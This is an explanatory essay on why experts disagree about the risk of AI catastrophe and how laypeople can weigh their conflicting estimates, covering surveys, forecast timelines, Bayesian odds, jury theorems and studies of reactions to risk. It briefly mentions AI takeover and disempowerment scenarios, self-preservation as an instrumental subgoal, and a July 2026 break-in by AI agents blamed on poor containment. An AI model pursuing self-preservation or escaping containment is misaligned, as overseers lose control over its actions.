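| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers, 2023 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% (10% in one version) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
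| AI safety leaders, 2026 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% |

Disempowerment means that humans lose control over their own future. In the institute's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The expected danger grows over the century in both scenarios. With slow progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 1 per cent by 2050. With rapid progress, the estimates rise to 1 per cent by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2050.

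Optimists and pessimists on the panel both attributed the difference to faster progress leaving politicians and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected the accidents to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

Experts think a disaster short of extinction is more likely than not. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent, compared with 35 per cent among the public. Experts and superforecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks, or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Someone who has heard only the argument about extinction could easily miss that experts are much more worried than the public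 about these smaller disasters.

### Who counts as an expert

The safety leaders' median is five times that of the researchers in 2023, and much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to specialise in safety. A researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is a fantasy is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent one. Selection can also lower the estimates of AI researchers, because people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone may refuse to build it, which would leave less worried people in the laboratories and on the conference lists.

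The 59 safety leaders also disagreed among themselves. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent.

Asking AI researchers in general avoids the worst of the selection problem, but many of them have never studied the risk. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) investigates why experts' estimates range from LeCun's near zero to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99 per cent. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. Hinton's warning about subgoals is based on it.

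The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that unfamiliarity affects how people judge the risk. But the cause could just as well run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The safety researchers were a little less familiar than the others with the practical side of machine learning.

Field found that opinions tended to cluster into two outlooks. People with one outlook see AI as a tool with no goals of its own, which humans can switch off if it misbehaves. Those with the other expect advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. When rating the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. These averages are rough because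 only 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and the safety group had about ten members, mostly from a fellowship programme he also belonged to.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15 per cent, so its results could also be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply. To guard against this, the invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't inflate the result, but it also means that some of the experts behind the best-known figure had hardly thought about the question.

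Superforecasters have a different qualification, which is their record of accurate predictions. That record covers only events whose outcomes are now known, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

### What the questions ask

A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, while 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 per cent other misuse and 8.8 per cent misinformation. Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with the end of the world.

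This is fair, but it doesn't show that researchers think the risk is negligible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could still reasonably worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening. UCL's 3.4 per cent and AI Impacts' 5 per cent aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability.

The ranking also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4.0 per cent of answers were about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what humans want. If no answer mentioned both topics, a combined category would reach 7.4 per cent, just ahead of jobs at 7.1. AI Impacts, which has an interest in defending its own survey, adds that only 4 per cent of the people UCL contacted responded.

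Fixed questions have problems too, because small changes in wording can change the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of its question about extinction or disempowerment. When it asked about future AI advances as the cause, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked only about cases in which humans fail to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. The narrower danger can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it. Perhaps mentioning lost control made people picture a particular story, which then seemed more likely.

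Definitions of catastrophe differ as well. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as the death of more than 10 per cent of the world's people, or over 800 million, within five years. An AI-designed plague that killed that many would count even if civilisation recovered, but a peaceful and permanent takeover by machines would not. The questions put to AI researchers in 2023 and to safety leaders in 2026 would count the takeover but not the plague. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so that person's estimate of catastrophe would depend heavily on the definition.

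Experts' estimates of AI risk also differ in the period they cover. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hinton gives a similar number, but for a period of decades.

None of this fully accounts for the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters who were worried about AI risk argue at length with sceptical ones, using one agreed definition, and the two groups remained far apart.

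### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts of when AI will reach a high level of ability also differ widely, partly because each group has a different level in mind. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives much later median dates of 2050 for the experts on its panel and 2047 for the superforecasters.

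The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is about a single profession, while the panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that ran every laboratory in the world but was a mediocre psychotherapist would not meet this milestone. The panel's dates also assume that AI reaches the milestone this century.

But the difference in milestones explains only part of the gap. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Apart from the word "virtually", this is at least as demanding as the panel's milestone, and the forecast date is about twenty years earlier. The panel answered in April and May, before another half a year of rapid progress, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of two decades.

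The wording of a question can shift these dates by decades. AI Impacts described human-level AI to researchers in two ways in 2023. They expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but an even chance only by 2116 that machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. The safety leaders' median date in February 2026 was 2033 for a slightly easier goal, AI that could automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs that existed in 2025.

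Two people who agree about how dangerous a given kind of AI would be can still differ by a factor of five on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Someone who accepts the panel's risk estimates and shares LeCun's view that progress will be gradual should put the chance near 2 per cent. Someone who accepts the same estimates but expects rapid progress, as the AI Futures Project does, should put it near 10 per cent. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, and gradual progress is the only alternative, the estimate is 2 + 8*p* per cent, or 6 per cent for a person who thinks the two equally likely.

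### What nearly all sides accept

Hardly any experts think AI is harmless. Only 1.4 per cent of the answers to UCL's open question expressed no worry. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent also agreed that these risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements, so experts who call the risks overstated often still think researchers should be concerned about them. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

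AI researchers are also often both hopeful and worried. Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent of AI researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

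Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all think AI companies have been careless about security. LeCun says many of them lack a basic understanding of it, and Bengio says discussions of security have not been thorough enough. Bengio and Hinton also asked for common containment standards in the letter they signed.

All three also believe that people can still prevent a catastrophe. Hinton told Kennedy that people could still do many things, but are putting far too little effort into them. Bengio has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop a safer form of AI. LeCun expects ordinary good engineering to be enough. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent, by contrast, implies little chance of prevention.

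## What a layperson can infer from experts who contradict each other

Someone who can't follow the technical arguments about AI can still learn something from experts who contradict each other. How much depends on how often such experts are right and whether they formed their opinions independently. A short calculation shows what a perfectly sensible listener would conclude, though real listeners may not reach the same conclusion.

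### One warning and one denial

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. This is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before hearing new evidence. An expert then tells her that a catastrophe is coming. She knows that experts like him are right 80 per cent of the time, so they give this warning in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 20 per cent where it isn't. The warning is therefore four times as probable if the danger is real as it is if the danger isn't, and this number is called the likelihood ratio.

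The quickest way to update the prior is to turn it into odds. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 9, which is 4 chances in 13, or about 31 per cent. This is far below the expert's 80 per cent reliability because most situations like hers are harmless. In a hundred of them, ten would be dangerous and produce eight warnings, while ninety would be harmless and produce eighteen, so only 8 of the 26 warnings would be true.

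If a second, equally reliable expert says that no catastrophe is coming, the layperson divides the odds of catastrophe by four and returns to her prior of 10 per cent, not to fifty-fifty. Two equally reliable experts who contradict each other give her no reason to change her prior, even if it is far from 50 per cent.

| What she hears | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 10% |
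| One warning | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One warning and one denial | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Six warnings and four denials, all independent | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Six warnings and four denials, each side repeating one school's view | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Five independent warnings and no denials | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

When six of ten independent experts warn of a risk and four deny it, the four denials cancel four of the warnings, and the remaining two multiply the odds by 16. But if the six all repeat one school of thought and the four all repeat another, a layperson has in effect heard only one warning and one denial.

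These results depend heavily on the assumption that experts are right 80 per cent of the time. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a 6 to 4 split among independent experts brings her probability to just 20 per cent. The close split is itself a reason to suspect that the experts are less reliable than she thought, since ten independent experts who were each right 80 per cent of the time would divide 6 to 4, or more evenly, only 12 per cent of the time.

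The listener's prior matters just as much. Someone who starts at 1 per cent and hears the ten independent experts, each right 80 per cent of the time, ends at 14 per cent instead of 64. Both listeners have reasoned correctly, so the public wouldn't agree even if everyone used the same experts ideally.

### Counting heads

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that seems to justify siding with the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. Each member of a group answers a question with one right and one wrong answer. If all members have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

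Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is almost always wrong.

Independence is hard to achieve. Jurors who vote in secret without discussing the case have still heard the same witnesses, so if a witness lies convincingly, they will tend to make the same mistake. Experts also share evidence, methods and ways of describing a problem. AI researchers can hardly avoid this, because nobody has yet observed a machine far more capable than people, and they all have to extrapolate from weaker ones.

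A hypothetical case shows how much shared evidence can matter. Suppose all AI experts rely on the same body of evidence, which is sound seven times in eight. When it is sound, nine experts in ten judge correctly, and when it is misleading, nine in ten are wrong. Each expert is therefore right 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose a listener thinks a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and 900 of 1,000 experts warn of one. She learns only which way the shared evidence points, so her odds rise sevenfold and her probability goes from 10 to 44 per cent. If the experts were equally accurate but independent, two warnings would raise it further than that, and 900 out of 1,000 would make her practically certain.

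Theorists have tried to rescue Condorcet's result by assuming that votes are independent once the shared influences are held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the theorem then requires members to be right more often than not under every possible set of influences. That is least plausible when the influences are misleading, which is when a listener most needs protection.

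The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second opinion adds anything to a first. If one expert has already warned of a danger, a second warning multiplies the odds by:

P(second warns, given that the first warned and the danger is real) / P(second warns, given that the first warned and there is no danger)

Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. A disciple is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a colleague who agrees with the first expert 80 per cent of the time, if he is no more likely to agree when the first expert is right. A second expert's agreement counts only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. Suppose he would repeat a true warning 90 per cent of the time and a false one 60 per cent of the time. His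 agreement multiplies the odds that the warning is true by 1.5, which raises the listener's confidence in it from 31 to 40 per cent. Agreement from a fully independent colleague would have raised it to 64 per cent.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that followers' opinions are not always worthless and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a young researcher's support for the worried camp is some evidence that its leaders argue well if she joined after studying both sides, even if she now repeats them word for word, but not if she joined because that camp had a job to offer.

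The 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey by AI Impacts provide somewhere between two and 2,778 independent opinions on AI risk, because they didn't all investigate it separately but also aren't just repeating the doctrines of two schools. A layperson has no good way to estimate the true number.

### Five ways to choose between experts

The simplest examples treat every expert as equally reliable. A listener could do better if she knew which experts to trust more, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, their track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

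A layperson can rarely judge the arguments directly, because most of what matters in a technical dispute is what Goldman calls esoteric: only specialists can tell whether it is true. But she can watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, she has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker signs. In *No Trespassing!*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) is more pessimistic. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

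This test doesn't help a layperson choose between the leading figures on AI. Hinton and LeCun each had a ready explanation for the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The test is more useful for less prominent experts. In Field's survey, for example, the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. A researcher's rejection of an argument is better evidence against it if the researcher has studied it.

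A layperson has strong evidence for a view when nearly all the other experts hold it and at least some of them reached it separately. When the numbers are closer, Goldman says, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. On AI, what most experts think also depends on who is counted as an expert, since safety specialists give far higher estimates of the risk than researchers in general. Levy points out that scientists have to rely on one another to get any work done. Only someone who knows a field well can tell whether its members defer to one another too much.

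Credentials are easy to look up, and they rule out many people. But they can't help a listener choose between Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award. They won it for technical work, while the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how governments would respond to the first serious accidents. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts judge questions outside their field. Almost anyone who gives an overall figure for AI risk has to do some of this, because no single field covers the whole question.

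Evidence about experts' interests can be very informative. Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. In the odds calculation, an expert's interest makes some statements nearly uninformative and others more informative. Suppose the head of an AI company would call AI safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe, and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. If a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, his reassurance should lower her estimate only to about 9 per cent. A warning from him is four times as probable if AI is dangerous, so it should raise her estimate to 31 per cent, as much as a warning from the 80 per cent reliable expert would.

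In practice, a layperson would need to know which view an expert's interests favour. A company might gain from seeming safe or from making its product sound immensely powerful, and a safety organisation needs worried donors. Levy adds that each side in a long dispute accuses the other of bias. Climate sceptics, for example, say that scientists depend on grants, and an outsider who doesn't know whom to trust will struggle to weigh that against oil money.

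Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of the five. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a record of predicting one. The years without one so far are very weak evidence about who is right. An expert who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe over 75 years, spread evenly, should put the chance of ten years without one at about 97 per cent, while an expert who thinks there is no risk should put it at 100 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would barely favour the second expert, and would do so even less if the danger comes mainly from later and more capable systems, as many of the worried experts believe.

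Experts do have records on smaller questions. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, and anyone will be able to check then whether it has. A correct forecast would show that the group understands the pace of progress, but not whether people can control the result. Levy also notes that experts often dispute what counts as a success. For example, researchers have linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, yet there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. Likewise, a supporter of Hinton and a supporter of LeCun could each count the July break-in in their own expert's favor.

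### The case for trusting laypeople to judge

Democracies need citizens to judge which experts to trust, since most citizens will never be able to assess the science themselves. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that anyone with a secondary education and a web browser can do this. She says a citizen should ask whether a speaker has the relevant expertise, is honest and responds to criticism from other experts, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree.

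Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question. Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and quotations out of context. She also gives a hypothetical example of a failure to respond to criticism that a layperson can recognise without knowing any anatomy. Someone says that no fossils link one species to another, a palaeontologist describes the series of fossils that connects four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the first speaker simply repeats the claim.

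Anderson tried the method on climate change, using only what a simple search would turn up. On Wikipedia she found a survey in which 97 per cent of actively publishing climatologists agreed that humans contribute significantly to warming. She also found the Oregon Petition there, which claimed 31,072 signatures from people who rejected the consensus. *Scientific American* had taken a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a PhD in climate science and found one active researcher among them. Anderson concludes that citizens can make these judgements, although she accepts that many Americans don't.

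Anderson's method is much less decisive on AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all belong to the highest level of expertise in her ranking. She counts it against scientists if they take their ideas to the press before making the case to other experts, but Hinton and LeCun both make much of their case about catastrophe in interviews. Experts also have no consensus on the overall size of the risk, and Anderson advises laypeople in that situation to suspend judgement until one forms.

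That is sensible advice about what to believe, and it matches the arithmetic, in which hearing one equally good expert on each side leaves a listener's prior unchanged. But it doesn't tell her how to vote on a bill this year, since voting no and staying home also have consequences. The method still works on narrower questions, such as whether any sizeable group of experts regards AI as harmless.

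*When the Experts Are Uncertain* (2013) answers Anderson differently, arguing that citizens can't avoid judging some of the experts' claims themselves and need habits and skills for doing it well. This seems right for the parts of the AI dispute that don't require technical knowledge, such as whether Jensen Huang's objection to Hinton's figure also rules out a figure of zero.

Levy draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that choosing between experts in a persistent dispute is a form of trespassing, and that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices must be at least as unreliable. In his view, people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's to extend trust they already have. Whether a university's professors impress someone depends on whether that person already trusts universities. If people could easily settle a dispute by looking at credentials or track records,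 they would have done so already.

This objection is strong against a layperson who picks a winner in the AI dispute, but weaker against one who gives several experts some weight. She still has to decide which experts to include, though misjudging one of several will affect her conclusion less than misjudging the only expert she follows.

### Advisers who want something

Economists have also studied advice that conflicts because advisers who know the answer want to influence the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models one adviser who knows a fact that the listener doesn't. He can say anything without penalty, and she then chooses an action that affects them both. She knows how his preferences differ from hers. The answer can lie anywhere on a scale, whereas Lupia and McCubbins's model of persuasion concerns a choice between two options.

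Suppose the right strictness for AI rules lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. A listener wants the rules set at the right level, and an adviser who knows that level wants them ten points stricter. If she believed every number he gave, he would add ten, and if she subtracted ten to correct for that, he would add twenty. He therefore can't credibly give her an exact number, and the most he can credibly tell her is whether the right level is above or below 30. If he says below, she picks 15, the middle of that range, and if he says above, she picks 65. When the right level is exactly 30, he wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. He prefers 15 when the right level is lower than 30 and 65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

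If the expert wanted rules only two points stricter than the layperson did, he could credibly distinguish five levels, but if he wanted them 25 or more points stricter, she could learn nothing from him. Sobel and Crawford show more generally that a biased adviser sends only coarse messages and that, under some further assumptions, the listener does better when the adviser's preferences are closer to her own.

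AI risk fits this model in that most people can't check an expert's estimate and experts face little penalty for giving a false one. It otherwise fits poorly, because no adviser knows how dangerous AI will be and listeners can only guess at each adviser's bias. The model's practical lesson still holds for campaigners and company executives. Listeners should pay attention to whether these people call the risk large or small, but not read much into the exact percentage.

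Krishna and Morgan added a second adviser in *A model of expertise* (2001). Both advisers know the answer, and the listener hears them one after the other. Consulting both instead of just one always helps her if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, one statement from each won't reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may.

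As far as experts' interests go, the model supports hearing one worried expert and one sceptic instead of two worried ones. But the second like-minded adviser is useless in the model because he knows exactly what the first one knows. If two worried researchers have done different experiments, the second may add a good deal, as in the odds example. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun also doesn't fit the model, because they don't differ mainly in what they want.

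Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), considered a different case, in which advisers can hide facts but can't invent them because the listener can verify what they say. Imagine that an AI company has a safety score from 0 to 10, which it can publish or withhold but can't falsify. A company with a 10 will publish. A listener who understands this will assume that a silent company scored 9 or less, so a company with a 9 will publish too, and so on down the scale until the listener assumes that a silent company scored zero. The listener therefore learns the truth without needing a rival adviser. But if the listener naively assumes that silent companies are average, companies with below-average scores have a reason to stay silent.

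A critic who can prove what the test score was would protect even a naive listener. Gentzkow and Kamenica, citing Milgrom and Roberts, write that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some adviser wants it known. That adviser must also have the proof. Critics of AI companies would often be glad to publish a bad test result, but usually only the company has it. Rules that require disclosure or give outsiders access would bring this part of the AI dispute closer to meeting these conditions. They could not reveal the probability of a catastrophe, because neither side has that information.

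### Averaging the experts

Real experts also give percentages instead of simple warnings and denials. Suppose one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, and the listener has no reason to prefer either. The ordinary average is 10.05 per cent. She could instead average the odds geometrically, which means multiplying them together and taking the square root:

- 0.1 per cent is odds of 0.001001, and 20 per cent is odds of 0.25
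- √(0.001001 × 0.25) = 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6 per cent

The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of six, and there is a case for each. The ordinary average is correct if the layperson thinks that one of the experts has the right probability and that each is equally likely to be right. Half of 20 per cent is already 10 per cent, so the average barely changes whether the sceptic says 0.1 per cent or one in a million.

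The geometric average treats those two sceptics very differently, which makes sense if a more extreme estimate reflects stronger evidence. It also gives the same result whether the listener averages before or after updating on new evidence. If both experts learn something that multiplies their odds by four, the geometric average of their odds is also multiplied by four. With the ordinary average, the listener would get 25 per cent if the experts updated before averaging, but 31 per cent if the average were updated instead.

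Extreme opinions can distort either result. If nine experts say 1 per cent and one says 99, the ordinary average is nearly 11 per cent and the geometric method gives 2.5 per cent. But if one expert says zero, the geometric average is zero whatever the others think. A listener who uses the geometric method has to assume that "no risk at all" isn't meant literally and replace the zero with a small number.

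Both kinds of average can also stay too close to the prior. Suppose two experts start from the same 10 per cent prior, each finds separate evidence, and each ends at 31 per cent. Either average gives 31 per cent, but combining the evidence gives 64 per cent, as two independent warnings did. Averaging is more suitable when the experts have seen much the same evidence and interpreted it differently, which is probably closer to the situation with AI.

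### Deciding without agreement

A voter doesn't always need to choose an average, because a decision depends only on whether the risk is above a certain level. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *r* the share of catastrophes that the precaution would prevent. If she wants the best result on average, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is greater than:

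*C* / (*r* × *L*)

If each life is valued at $10 million, a catastrophe that kills two million people is a loss of $20 trillion. A testing scheme that costs $1 billion and would prevent one in ten such catastrophes is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.05 per cent. An equally effective delay that costs $100 billion is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5 per cent.

| Estimate of the risk | $1 billion testing scheme | $100 billion delay |
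|---|---|---|
| Sceptical expert, 0.1% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Worried expert, 20% | Worth it | Worth it |
| Ordinary average, 10% | Worth it | Worth it |
| Geometric average, 1.6% | Worth it | Not worth it |

The two experts' estimates differ by a factor of 200, but both experts support the testing scheme, so the voter can support it without deciding who is right. The delay is harder to judge because the experts disagree about it and the two methods of averaging their estimates give different answers.

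A bigger catastrophe lowers the thresholds in proportion. If 800 million people would die, the delay would be worthwhile at any risk above about 0.01 per cent, and the sceptical expert's estimate would justify it. An expert who still opposed it would probably doubt *r* instead. If a delay in one country only let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead, *r* could be zero or negative, and then no estimate of the risk would be high enough to justify the delay. Voters therefore need to ask experts both how likely a catastrophe is and whether a precaution would work.

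Better containment for AI models that can hack costs far less than a general delay. LeCun and Hinton could both support a rule requiring it, since LeCun blames poor containment for the July break-in.

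## How people react when experts contradict each other

If one expert warns of a risk and an equally good expert denies it, a listener's view of the risk should not change. Researchers have tested how people actually react, mostly with risks from pollution and climate change, and have reached different conclusions.

Suppose two studies put the risk of a disease at 110 and 240 cases per million people. One person might settle on the midpoint, 175. Another, who fears the worst, might choose a figure close to 240. A third might decide that the researchers don't know and keep her existing opinion.

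### Leaning towards the higher estimate

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, surveyed 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Participants imagined having to move to one of two areas that differed only in the risk of a disease linked to pollution. For Area A, they saw two studies with different results. For Area B, they saw a single, certain figure, which a computer adjusted until they found the two areas equally good. Someone who averaged the two studies would find the areas equally good when Area B's figure was midway between the two results.

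The table shows the results for nerve disease, where the midpoint was always 175. The last column, calculated from the average answers, would be 50 per cent if people averaged the studies and 100 per cent if they believed only the higher one.

| Studies, in the order shown | Did people learn that the second study was newer? | Average answer | Weight on the higher study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, then 200 | No | 178 | 57% |
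| 200, then 150 | No | 178 | 56% |
| 150, then 200 | Yes | 182 | 64% |
| 200, then 150 | Yes | 174 | 48% |
| 110, then 240 | No | 191 | 62% |
| 240, then 110 | No | 170 | 46% |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 197 | 67% |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 159 | 38% |

Much of the apparent alarm at the top of the table comes from the order in which people saw the studies. When the two estimates were far apart, people leaned towards whichever they saw last, and leaned further if they knew it was newer. Averaging each pair of opposite orders cancels this out and leaves a weight of 53 to 56 per cent on the higher estimate, which is a small tilt towards the worse news.

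Some participants also reacted more extremely than the averages show. When the newer study's estimate was 240, 23 of 94 people answered exactly 240, and when it was 110, 18 of 74 answered exactly 110. About a quarter of each group therefore gave the older study no weight. It makes sense to trust a newer study more if it corrects an older one, but participants had no information that it did.

People also judged a risk to be greater when estimates extended further above the average than below it. In questions about lymph cancer, the studies always averaged 130 cases per million, but people worried more when the results ranged from 125 to 155 than when they ranged from 105 to 135. Experts' estimates of AI risk are skewed in the same direction as the more worrying set.

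Viscusi's later surveys found much stronger alarm. Aldy and Viscusi (2013), in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, explain that the effect is modest when the conflicting estimates come from a single institution and much larger when they come from different ones. If a government expert and a meat industry expert disagree, people tend to dismiss the lower estimate and move towards the worst case. Distrust of industry can't be the whole reason, because the high estimate got extra weight whether it came from government or industry. Smokers gave the high estimate less weight than non-smokers did and were more likely to take a simple average. Living with a known risk may make people harder to alarm, or people who are hard to alarm may be more likely to smoke.

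Economists call a dislike of unknown odds "ambiguity aversion," and Aldy and Viscusi regard it as irrational. They argue that if a risk is equally likely to be high or low, people should treat it as the average of the two. Viscusi and colleagues point out that uncertainty can even be an advantage. If two slot machines have equally good odds on average, but the odds of only one are known, a gambler should prefer the other, because she can keep playing if it pays well and stop if it doesn't.

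That argument for welcoming uncertainty doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe, because nobody could escape one. The fact that a mistake can't be undone is a reason to take precautions at a lower probability, but not to believe that the probability is higher. Someone who confuses the two will be badly calibrated even if she votes sensibly.

### A real dispute about a new danger

Britain's mad cow crisis is an example of conflicting estimates outside a survey. Vets diagnosed the first case of the cattle disease, BSE, in 1986. British officials insisted for years that beef was safe, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. That year one scientist estimated that between 500 and 500,000 people in Britain would eventually die of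 it. By November 2013, 177 had died.

Aldy and Viscusi consider the episode one of the best-documented overreactions to a new risk, and think some scientists overreacted too. Newspapers encouraged readers' alarm. One imagined a future Britain with half a million deaths a year, euthanasia clinics working overtime and the Channel Tunnel blocked with concrete.

People reported calmer reactions in polls. In April 1996, a month after the announcement, 17 per cent of people in a Gallup poll in England said they were eating less steak and other cuts of beef, and 10 per cent said they had stopped eating beef. Another 7 per cent were vegetarian. Most of the rest presumably carried on as before, although the upper estimate of 500,000 deaths was nearly 1 per cent of the population.

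It's also hard to say how much of the reaction came from the conflict between experts. After years of official reassurance, people had just learned that a danger was real, and that would have been alarming even if every scientist had agreed on the number of deaths. When asked another question that April, 46 per cent said the government was more concerned with protecting farmers, while only 21 per cent said it was more concerned with protecting the general public.

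### Falling back on one's own opinion

Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, found a different reaction among 608 university students. The students first saw a graph of past temperatures at their nearest weather station, where the yearly average had been 63.5 degrees Fahrenheit over the previous decade. They then marked their best guess for the 2011–2020 average on a drawing of a thermometer, along with a high and a low guess chosen so that the true average had only a 5 per cent chance of falling outside that range.

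Next the students broke a seal in the booklet and found two forecasts, which Cameron had invented. One, attributed to government scientists, was either 65.5 or 66.5 degrees. The other, attributed to environmental groups, was either 66.5 or 69.5. The forecasts therefore matched for some students and differed by as much as four degrees for others. The students then marked a new best guess and a new range.

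The students' average guess hardly moved, from 66.6 degrees to 66.7. In the simplest analysis, they gave their own first guess a weight of about 43 per cent and each of the two sources about 29 per cent. The environmental groups' forecast was never the lower one, so students who leaned towards the worse news should have given it more weight than the government's, but on average they didn't. This is good evidence against such a leaning, but it isn't conclusive, because students may have trusted government scientists more, which would have hidden the effect.

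The students' best guesses moved closer together after they saw the contradictory forecasts, with the standard deviation falling from 2.8 degrees to 1.9.

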